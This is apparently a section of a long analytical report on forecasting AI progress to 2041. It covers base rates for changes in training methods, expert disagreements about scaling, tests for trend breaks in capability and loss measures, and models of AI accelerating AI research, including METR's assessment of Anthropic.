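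Once the method worked, developers scaled it up quickly. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, January 2026) attributed major capability gains to growing reinforcement learning compute. A forecaster in 2022 could have named this as a likely next step, but would have had little basis for predicting that it would come in 2024 rather than 2027.

### A base rate for changes of recipe

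If changes arrive at random, at a constant average rate of r a year, the chance that none arrives in t years is:

**chance of no change = e^(−rt)**

The training recipe changed five times in the 14 years from 2012 to 2026, a rate of 0.36 changes a year. At that rate, the chance of no change is e^(−0.71), or 49%, over two years and e^(−5.4), or about 0.5%, over fifteen.

A forecaster might instead count only two of the five changes as fundamental, the arrival of deep networks and the move to pretraining one general model. On this view, the transformer is a better kind of deep network, and human feedback and reasoning are extra training stages for a pretrained model. The rate then falls to 0.14 fundamental changes a year, and the chance of seeing none rises to 75% over two years and 12% over fifteen.

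| What counts as a change | Number and period | None in 2 years | None in 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 5 in 14 years | 49% | 0.5% |
| All except AlexNet | 4 in 14 years | 56% | 1% |
| Deep networks and pretraining | 2 in 14 years | 75% | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's paradigm shifts | 2 in 38 years | 90% | 45% |

The second row corrects a bias in the first by starting the count just after AlexNet. The record starts in 2012 because AlexNet appeared then, so counting it as one of the events makes changes look more frequent than they were.

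The last row uses a coarser history from *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk. His history starts in 1988 and includes two shifts, one from programs that search through possible moves to statistical learning from large data sets, and another from statistical learning to training huge neural networks.

So the chance that the recipe lasts fifteen years ranges from about 0.5% to 45%, depending on what counts as a change. More historical data would not settle what to count, because that depends on what the forecast is for. Human feedback and reasoning both changed the kind of data developers needed, so a data forecaster should count them. Someone forecasting chips could reasonably count none of the five, because AlexNet ran on Nvidia graphics chips and Nvidia's chips have remained central through every later change.

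A constant rate is also only a rough assumption. The gaps between changes have shortened from about five years to two, if pretraining is dated to GPT-3 in 2020. More researchers, compute for experiments and help from AI could shorten them further. But companies have built their chips, software and data supply around the present recipe, which could slow changes. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), told Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* that companies like scaling because it is a low-risk way to invest, while research might produce nothing.

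The chance of no change in two years would fall from 49% to 24% if the true rate were twice the five-change rate, and rise to 70% if it were half. The formula also assumes that the changes arrived independently, although reinforcement learning for reasoning depended on having a strong pretrained model to start from.

The rate is uncertain too because the record is so short. If every order of magnitude for the rate seemed equally likely before looking at the record, averaging over the rates that remain plausible after n changes in T years gives:

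**chance of no change = (T/(T + t))ⁿ**

With five changes in 14 years, this gives a 51% chance that the recipe lasts two years and a 2.6% chance that it lasts fifteen. With two changes, the chances are 77% and 23%. As with the cost trends of other technologies, uncertainty about the rate has a much larger proportional effect on the distant forecast than on the near one.

These figures are for frontier models in general. If transformative AI arrived within two years, that would be some evidence of a new method, so a forecaster who started with a 75% chance of no fundamental change should lower that estimate. It falls to 60% if such a change would double the chance of arrival within two years, and to 38% if it would make arrival five times as likely.

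### Those who expect the present recipe to suffice

Amodei is about 90% confident that within ten years AI companies will have what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He says he still holds his 2017 hypothesis that clever new methods matter much less than compute, the quantity and breadth of data, the length of training, a suitable objective and numerical stability. He also says reinforcement learning is repeating the history of pretraining. Developers began with narrow tasks such as mathematics contests and are moving to broader ones, and he expects models to generalise as the range of tasks grows.

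Amodei's main technical doubt concerns work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a basic scientific discovery or writing a novel. He also accepts that people must learn differently in some way, because models need trillions of words, far more than people see. He guesses that this difference doesn't matter, partly because pretraining may also do some of what evolution did for the human brain, and partly because trained models learn well from material in their context.

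If Amodei is right, a forecaster can already describe much of a system in 2041 as a large network trained on broad data, with an objective that keeps yielding gains as compute grows. But his list has held up since 2017 largely because it is so general. It covers reinforcement learning for reasoning, for example, but does not specify how much compute that stage would take or what practice tasks it would need, and a forecast of compute or data depends on those details.

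Convergence Analysis' *Pathways to short TAI timelines* sets out seven ways transformative AI could arrive by 2035. Five rely on more compute, on AI improving AI, or on both, and two rely on a new approach to development. The report doesn't rank them by likelihood, so the count is little evidence of which kind is more probable. But the report shows that arrival by 2035 is compatible with either side of this dispute.

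### Those who expect a missing idea

Sutskever divides recent AI development into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. In November 2025 he said that AI was returning to research, "just with big computers", and doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. His main reason was that models generalise far worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, but who is likely to have a worse career than a student who does well after 100 hours.

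Three days later Sutskever clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). The rapid progress of 2026 is therefore consistent with his view. His view would be easier to test if he named a task that scaled-up models will still fail at, but he says he can't discuss his ideas freely.

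Sutskever does discuss one possible change, wider use of value functions. In simple reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score, and it learns nothing until then. A value function estimates along the way whether the attempt is going well, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever expects this to make reinforcement learning more efficient, but he thinks developers could get the same results more slowly without it, so by his account it would not supply the missing idea.

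SSI's plans suggest which parts of Sutskever's distant system we can know now. He imagines a system like a very able fifteen-year-old that knows fairly little at first and learns each job by doing it. Forecasts of training text would be a poor guide to such a system. Chip forecasts might still be useful, since SSI is also investing in large-scale computing. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported its deal with Nvidia in July, and a month later Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the company's funding at $7 billion.

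Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, argues more specifically that predicting text will not lead to human-level intelligence, and that machines need to learn how the physical world works from video and other sensory data. If he is right, we know something about the kind of data a distant system will use, but we can't infer much about the amount from today's ratios of text to parameters.

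Byrnes expects the largest change from current methods. He thinks a future type of AI will not depend on training data for its capabilities, and that an efficient version will need very little compute to go from a random starting state to general intelligence. If so, the chips of 2041 would be far more than enough, and counting them would barely help predict when such a system will arrive. Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, and he presents this as an expectation rather than a design. Nobody has shown such a system working at scale, so the possibility deserves some weight in a fifteen-year forecast but little in a two-year one.

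### Yudkowsky's case against long-range forecasts

Yudkowsky argues that the date of advanced AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know, and how much computing power AI needs at that level of knowledge. Forecasters can extend a graph of the first, but they have no good measure of the second and almost no idea of the third. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach 10 trillion operations a second by about 2010. They reached that speed in 2008, but the human-level AI he expected to follow did not arrive.

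Yudkowsky's best example of an unforeseeable change begins with the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films. In 2007 the leading entry averaged the results of 107 models, because researchers had no standard way to improve a single model by using much more computation. Wider neural networks helped little, and deeper ones didn't work. Fifteen years later, developers were training transformers on much of the web. An expert in 2007 who expected the best methods of the day to stay in use would have got almost everything about the later recipe wrong.

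He applied the same reasoning in 2021 to the biological anchors forecast. He wrote that advanced AI arriving in 2025 might use a route that some researchers already knew, but that AI arriving in 2040 would use one that nobody yet knew how to take.

Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that no such shift has happened as of 2026. He sees only two kinks in the trends, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and another around 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and he doesn't think the 2024 kink was big enough to count. Others think it was exactly what Yudkowsky had in mind, because it changed how performance grows with compute, so the dispute is again about what counts as a change. Even on Alexander's count, six years without a shift is weak evidence that the next fifteen will pass without one. If shifts came every seven years on average, there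 would be a 42% chance of seeing none in six years.

Yudkowsky's guesses about particular methods had mixed results. He doubted that mixture-of-experts, the usual form of sparse design, would go anywhere, but Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 both use it. He also suspected that scaling up the GPT design would level off at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Pretraining has kept improving models since then, but developers also changed the recipe, so this guess is hard to score. His mistake about mixture-of-experts supports his broader point, because he correctly predicted that some improvement of this kind would come but doubted one that worked.

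Yudkowsky does expect that by 2041 researchers will know a cheaper way to build a given kind of AI than any they know now, because knowledge accumulates and is rarely lost. His argument gives no way to estimate how much cheaper it will be, or what the training would consist of.

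## Testing whether progress has been continuous

Every projection so far extends a past rate of growth, so it fails if progress jumps or changes speed. Since 2023, AI progress has had one well-supported change of speed, in 2024, and a possible second in 2026 that researchers still dispute.

### Jumps measured in years of earlier progress

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, published a survey of abrupt progress in 2020. Katja Grace and colleagues there measured a jump by how long the earlier trend would have taken to cover the same distance:

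**size of jump in years = (new value − value the trend predicted for that date) ÷ earlier progress per year**

Suppose a record stands at 100 and has been rising by 2 units a year. A year later, when the trend predicts 102, an invention raises it to 150. The jump of 48 units equals 24 years of progress at the earlier rate. If the record had instead been growing by 2% a year, the same jump would equal about 19 years of progress, so the result depends partly on whether the researcher assumes a linear or an exponential trend.

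AI Impacts defined a discontinuity as a sudden jump of at least ten years' worth of progress, and a large one as a jump of more than 100 years' worth. It examined just under 40 technological trends and found ten events that caused large discontinuities clearly visible in the data, along with several dozen smaller or less certain ones. The largest jump was about 7,000 years, when the atomic bomb increased the energy that explosives released per kilogram. Others came from the first transatlantic telegraph cable, a superconductor discovered in 1987 and the George Washington Bridge.

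Large jumps do happen, but we can't use the survey to estimate their base rate, because AI Impacts found many of its cases by looking for inventions that people thought had been abrupt. A random sample of technologies would contain fewer large jumps. The bridge is an interesting case for AI because it needed no scientific breakthrough. Its builders paid for a span nearly twice as long as the previous record, and an AI company could likewise decide to spend ten times as much as anyone else on one training run.

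The survey also covered some AI. Between 1984 and 2018, the largest jump in the ratings of the best chess programs was worth about four years of progress at the earlier rate, so none reached ten years. AlexNet's improvement was also worth less than ten years, although AI Impacts had only two earlier years of results to compare it with.

Measuring jumps in years of progress at the previous rate makes a discontinuity much harder to achieve in a fast-moving field. Explosives had improved so slowly that almost any big advance would have equalled centuries of progress. According to Epoch AI, the best models gained about 6 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index before reasoning models arrived. At that rate, a ten-year jump would be about 60 points. Claude Fable 5, released more than three years after GPT-4, scores only 36 points higher. An advance could therefore be transformative without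 counting as a discontinuity by this measure.

### How a jump differs from a trend break

A trend break changes the rate of progress, so a forecaster who misses one makes an error that keeps growing. Missing a jump gives a fixed error, because progress resumes at its old rate afterward. Suppose an index gains 6 points a year. If it jumps by 12 points, it is 12 points, or two years, ahead of its old trend, and it will still be that far ahead a decade later. If its rate rises to 14 points a year instead, it is 8 points ahead after one year and 80 points ahead after ten.

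A temporary speed-up looks like a trend break while it lasts and like a jump afterwards. Suppose the length of task that models can complete normally doubles every seven months. For two years it doubles every three and a half months, because developers are scaling up a new stage of training that started out very cheap. When that stage becomes expensive, the old rate returns. By then, models can complete tasks about 11 times as long as the old trend predicted. This puts them two years ahead of that trend, and the lead stops growing. During the two years of faster growth, nobody could tell from the task-length data alone whether the faster rate would last.

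Smoothness also depends on the length of time considered. If a company releases one model a year and each is 10 points better than the last, its best score in any given month rises by either 0 or 10. Over a decade it rises by 100 points and stays within 10 points of a straight line. Real progress has been similarly uneven. By Epoch AI's scores, the frontier gained only 0.3 points in the year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then 16 points in the next ten months.

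### Fitting one line or two

Two lines always fit past data at least as well as one, because they have more numbers to adjust. A fairer test is whether they predict data that they have not been fitted to. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used this test on four measures of capability:

1. Take the results up to some early date, such as June 2024, and fit each candidate curve to them.
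2. Use each curve to predict the scores of models released over the next six months, and record the typical error.
3. Add the next model to the fitting data and repeat, until the data run out.
4. Pick the curve with the smallest average error, then check whether leaving out any single model, or any short stretch of the record, would change the winner.

Epoch AI compared eight curves, including a single straight line, a line with a possible break, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. Its broad conclusions stayed the same across four ways of preparing the data, one of which counted all the main releases from three companies instead of only the record-setting models.

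The pair of lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on three of the four measures. But several other accelerating curves did about as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate precisely. The test therefore provides strong evidence of a break but barely helps in choosing a long-range projection. The pair also relies on a distinction that no outside forecaster could have drawn before OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024.

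### The acceleration of 2024

The three measures on which progress sped up were the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index built from several mathematics benchmarks. On these, reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

On the Epoch index, reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and other models by 6. In straight-line fits to the record-setting scores in Epoch AI's data, the reasoning line was about 5 points above the non-reasoning line in September 2024. That gap equals about nine months of progress at the earlier rate, which is a tiny jump by AI Impacts' standard. The change in slope matters far more because it adds 8 points every year.

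The date of the break is less certain. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI put it in April 2024, five months before any reasoning model was available, with a 90% increase in the rate. For METR's time horizon, it found a 40% increase in October 2024. The method could explain part of the difference. If the two lines have to meet at the break, a sudden jump in September makes them meet earlier. With a gap of 5 points and slopes that differ by 8 points a year, they cross about seven months before the jump.

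Some of the acceleration may really have begun earlier, though. Non-reasoning models gained 11 points between February 2024 and February 2025, after gaining almost nothing in the year before, and reasoning can't explain that change. Perhaps GPT-4 was unusually far ahead of its time, and other developers caught up during the flat year.

The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working machine-learning code, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of work. The WeirdML data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break.

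The three measures that agree are less independent than they appear, because all rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. They are good evidence that the pace of progress on such tasks roughly doubled, but much weaker evidence about work that is hard to check, which makes up a large part of what a transformative system would have to do.

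### METR's time horizons

In 2025 METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026 it revised its set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of about four months for models released since 2024, or eightfold growth a year. After two years, the faster rate gives a time horizon about six times as long as the slower rate does, and after fifteen years, about 640,000 times as long.

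These rates appear to be more reliable than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, including the tasks they failed. Counting people's failures raised the time horizons by 28–47%, and a plausible systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, yet the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged, but one that grows with task length would change it, which could happen if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data from METR.

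A deeper problem is that equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimated how hard 228 tasks were for 26 AI systems, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. By METR's original estimates, GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 5 minutes in 2023 and o1 reached about 40 minutes in December 2024. Much of the growth over that period was therefore in the range where difficulty hardly rose. Each doubling since then has required more improvement, so this problem does not explain the fast growth of 2025 and 2026.

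*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest results on tasks relevant to automating AI research. The new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. That fits the suspicion that the acceleration is strongest where answers are easy to check. To show that judgement is improving more slowly, METR would need results on judgement tasks from several generations of models.

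### OpenAI's loss in 2026

The losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 show a much sharper change than any of the capability measures. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports losses on OpenAI's held-out code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the latest models. At METR, Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, fitted two connected lines to the losses of the 13 models, leaving out one that OpenAI had not released. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other reasonable fits gave speedups of between 4 and 10 times.

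The ratio is so high partly because the earlier slope was close to zero. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by about 0.08, but Don't Worry About the Vase points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. If the earlier slope had been 0.011 instead of 0.022, the same progress in 2026 would have produced a ratio of 14, so the new slope is more informative to a forecaster than the ratio.

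In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation than a lasting acceleration. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated, and quickly trained larger models on chips it already had. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have been long enough, since the largest runs usually take three or four months. gw does not claim certainty, but calls this explanation the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

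The two explanations lead to very different forecasts. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki associates a loss of about 0.76 with the first groundbreaking results in mathematics and expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. The table shows how long the loss would take to fall from 0.76 to 0.69. The middle row uses the average rate since GPT-3.5, which is the natural choice if 2026 was mostly delayed progress.

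| Assumed rate | Fall in loss per year | Time from 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| The 2026 rate continues | 0.156 | 5 months |
| Average since late 2022 | About 0.06 | 14 months |
| The earlier rate returns | 0.022 | Just over 3 years |

Nine months of data is too little to settle which row is right. If gw is correct, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the delayed improvements, so OpenAI's next one or two pretrained models will be a useful test. Plotting the same losses against training compute, as Raschka would like, would also help. The published chart gives only dates, so it doesn't show whether the loss fell because of much larger runs or better methods, which would have different implications.

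Techkoll reports that METR found no matching break in 2026 in either the Epoch index or METR's own capability index. METR would have expected one if loss tracks at least part of what makes a model intelligent. Its tentative explanation, described earlier, is that models also differ in how well they use additional output. Epoch AI's scores for the first half of the year also show nothing unusual in overall capability. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5, which set records in April and June, both scored within 2 points of the line that reasoning models had followed since 2024. The break in loss is therefore not yet evidence that capabilities as a whole have sped up again.

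Some of the change could also be an artefact of measurement. Toby Ord has raised this worry about the shape of the curve, and OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out data set is small. OpenAI also tests on code, and recent models train on more code, which could make their loss fall faster than their general ability to predict text improves. Losses on code and on other text were strongly correlated in the open-weight models that Ivanov studied, which makes this concern less serious, though OpenAI's data mix could have changed more than the open developers' did.

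The 2024 tokenizer change can't have caused a break two years later. But if it hid some earlier progress, the true earlier slope was steeper than 0.022 and the acceleration was smaller than it looks.

### One speed-up at each company

Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, is a partial check on these explanations. It runs from Claude 1 to Anthropic's latest internal models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that Anthropic measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026 than before, but the change is less clear than in OpenAI's curve, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

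This partly supports gw's account, since the company that had not stalled shows the smaller break. But if Anthropic really did speed up too, a backlog at OpenAI can't be the whole cause, and something common to both companies, such as more compute or more help from AI, must have contributed.

Anthropic's capability scores also began rising faster, and METR estimated in its report on the company that recent progress was about twice as fast as before. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph and found that the points fit quite well with a jump when Mythos, Anthropic's largest type of model, arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a smaller increase in slope is harder to rule out with so few models. If there was such a jump, part of the apparent doubling would not recur without another increase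 in model size.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist separated the frontier by company. On the Epoch index, the 2024 doubling in the rate of progress came from OpenAI, which overtook its rivals and for a while was the frontier. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their rate also roughly doubled, from a slightly higher starting rate, and Anthropic caught up. Each company sped up once, so the two doublings do not amount to a fourfold speed-up of the industry's frontier. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may simply be the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI.

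Epoch AI's scores broadly fit this pattern. The score of Anthropic's best model rose by about 13 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, then by about 22 points a year until June 2026. But Anthropic already had a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, months before the faster rise began. That model scored more than 7 points above the company's previous best, which looks like a separate jump. nostalgebraist's explanation would still work if Anthropic used only a little reinforcement learning at first and scaled it up in late 2025, but outsiders don't know how much it used.

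If the speedups in 2024 and 2025 came from two companies adopting the same method at different times, the better forecast is a steady rate of progress until someone finds another method of similar importance, because a company can adopt a given method only once. A forecaster who treats the speedups as two successive doublings of the frontier's speed may expect a third. The main alternative explanation is that AI systems have begun to speed up AI research, which would allow the acceleration to continue.

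### Months, years and decades

From month to month, the frontier has advanced surprisingly steadily since late 2024. A straight line through the 13 record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026 rises by 14 points a year, and every model is within about 2 points of it, or about two months of progress. This somewhat exaggerates the regularity because it leaves out models that didn't set a record. The pace was also far less even in 2023 and 2024. Individual companies' scores and losses are more erratic than the combined frontier, so a forecast for the whole industry should have smaller errors than one for OpenAI or Anthropic alone.

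Over several years, the important uncertainty is whether the trend will break again. The Epoch index goes back about four years and contains one widely accepted break. At that rate, the calculation used for changes of training recipe gives a 67% chance of no further break in the next two years and a 21% chance of none in fifteen. If the disputed change in 2026 also counts, the chances fall to 44% and 4%. These numbers are rough because the record is very short, and the next break could be a slowdown.

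Few measures of AI capability cover a whole decade. The long series that exist, such as chess ratings and training compute, look fairly smooth on a logarithmic scale, but they aren't good evidence that general capability will follow a straight line to 2041. Chess is a single narrow task, and companies can steadily increase compute by spending more. The rate of progress on the Epoch index doubled once in the four years it covers, so the rate could change several times before 2041. An early change would affect the forecast far more than a late one.

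## Combining the inputs when AI speeds up AI research

Better algorithms come from experiments that require compute, and AI systems now do part of that research. Predicting training compute and algorithmic efficiency separately and multiplying the results therefore gives a flawed forecast of effective compute.

### Compute as an input to algorithmic progress

Economists often model research as a process in which inputs produce ideas, and ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Whitfill and colleagues apply this to algorithms in an appendix to their forecast of METR's time horizon:

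**dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ**

A is algorithmic efficiency, E is the compute used for experiments and L is research labour. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is the importance of labour relative to compute. A larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a larger λ means that extra input helps more. When the inputs grow steadily, efficiency settles into steady growth too:

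**growth of A = (λ/β) × [(1 − α) × growth of E + α × growth of L]**

All three growth rates are in logarithms. Suppose λ/β is 1, labour and compute matter equally, experiment compute grows 4-fold a year and labour grows 1.5-fold. Algorithms then improve √(4 × 1.5)-fold, or about 2.45-fold, a year. If growth in experiment compute falls to 1.5-fold a year, algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year. A forecaster who lowered the compute forecast but left algorithmic progress at 2.45-fold a year would overestimate the algorithmic gain after ten years by a factor of about 135.

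The main forecast by Whitfill and colleagues sets α to zero, so neither human nor AI labour affects progress. The growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to the growth rate of research compute. If compute grew twofold a year instead of fourfold, its logarithmic growth rate would halve, and a time horizon that had doubled every 7 months would double every 14.

They applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80% of the time would be delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens during the slowdown.

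A single slope relating compute to time horizon explained about 91% of the variation within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which has models of several sizes trained with the same methods. The relationship levelled off somewhat for the largest models. This result supports the half of the model that links time horizon to compute, but it doesn't test the assumption that extra labour is useless. The dates also start from a seven-month doubling time, and METR now estimates about four months for recent models, so the lengths of the delays are more useful than the dates.

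### The returns parameter r

The ratio λ/β is the returns parameter, r. According to Davidson, a common way to estimate it is:

**r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs**

If efficiency doubles each time total research input doubles, r is 1. This parameter becomes critical when AI does the research, because better algorithms let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which then find further improvements.

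In the simplest case, AI labour is the only input, its quantity rises in proportion to efficiency, A, and the number of chips stays the same. Each doubling of efficiency then doubles the research input, which is enough for r more doublings. With β set to 1, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, so if the first takes six months, the second takes 6 × 2^(1−r) months.

- If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. An infinite number of them would fit into about 46 months, so progress would keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped it.
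- If r is 1, efficiency doubles every six months indefinitely.
- If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and the tenth takes 21 months.

A different β changes these speeds but leaves the threshold at 1. In Davidson's illustrative chart, the curves for values above the threshold rise steeply within five to eight months of full automation.

The threshold is higher if research also needs experiments. If labour and compute are equally important and the number of chips is fixed, doubling AI labour multiplies the total input by only √2. A runaway then requires r to exceed 2, unless better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. When α is zero, as in the main forecast by Whitfill and colleagues, no value of r produces a runaway. Much of the disagreement about feedback is therefore about α, which nobody has measured at a developer whose compute has stopped growing.

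Estimates of r are probably also somewhat too high, because scale-dependence inflates measured algorithmic progress while training runs are growing. Replacing the higher yearly gain in Davidson's invented example (3.3x) with the lower one (2.5x) would cut an r of 1.2 to about 0.9, changing the forecast from a runaway to a slowdown. Davidson expects the real correction to be small, but even a small one could change the forecast if r is close to the threshold.

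### Davidson's compute-centric model

In 2023 Tom Davidson built a model of the whole process at Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It asks how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. The calculation has four main steps:

1. Estimate the effective compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task.
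2. Estimate how much less would be enough for 20% of tasks. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times less.
3. Interpolate between the two, to give the share of tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute.
4. Simulate spending, chips and algorithms over time until the largest training run has covered the gap.

The last step adds feedback. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) explains that investors spend more as powerful AI gets closer, and that AI takes over tasks in hardware and software research before it can do everything. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, Davidson's model takes its training requirements from the biological anchors forecast and its treatment of automation from economics.

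The median result was three years, which requires effective compute to grow about 22-fold a year on average to increase by a factor of 10,000. If compute grew fourfold and algorithms threefold a year with no feedback, the same increase would take 3.7 years. Feedback makes a fairly small difference in that comparison, but compute growth might otherwise have slowed by then, in which case feedback would account for much more of the increase.

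The result depends heavily on the 10,000-fold gap, which nobody can observe in advance. At 22-fold growth a year, a 100-fold gap would take 18 months to close and a million-fold gap would take four and a half years. The model also ties capability to effective compute in the largest run. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models came from small training runs, which fits that assumption only if algorithms account for most of the recent growth.

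### The AI Futures model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published a more detailed model, the *AI Futures Model*. It forecasts milestones from the full automation of coding to superintelligence. Its forecast for full coding automation was three to five years later than that of the group's previous model, largely because, in the new model, AI speeds up research less before that point.

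The model splits research effort into two parts. One is the number of experiments that a developer can run, which depends on compute and on how much of the coding AI can do. The other is research taste, meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run. Software efficiency then follows the same kind of equation as before:

**research effort = research taste × experiment throughput**

**dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort**

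Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, S. More effective compute produces AIs with better taste, which in this model can compensate for a shortage of chips, because a researcher with better taste learns more from each experiment. Improvements in taste alone are enough for a runaway if m, the number of doublings of taste for each doubling of effective compute, exceeds β. With the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, this happened in 38% of simulations.

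Research taste is very hard to measure, and the model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduced the number to eight. Its median forecast was that AI would do over 99% of AI research by late 2032, even without full coding automation or superhuman research taste. The simpler model was still imprecise, with most of its simulations showing AI efficiency rising between 1,000-fold and 10-million-fold by 2035.

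In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecast update, even the most aggressive forecaster gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) thought it was, as they report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. When they kept only the full model's simulations that matched the November speed-up, the median date for an AI system that could replace a company's human researchers became February 2027. The date was later when the simulations also had to match a lower speed-up in May, and several simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

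The whole team now expects such a system in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Its forecast changed a lot in three months, and the biggest single reason was METR's assessment of one company.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on an eleven-week study of research at Anthropic, which a small team carried out from August to October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on staffing and AI use, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and the compute used for different kinds of training.

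The public estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

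METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. On a log scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7x, the figure Lifland and colleagues used. The same calculation for METR's plausible range of 1.3x to 3x gives an AI contribution of 1.2x to 2.4x. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR thought other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

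METR also found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training fully on its own. Anthropic says that Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research and development, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

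Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's staff disagreed about some of it. The reasons for the 80% guess were also redacted, so the guess should carry much less weight than the benchmark result.

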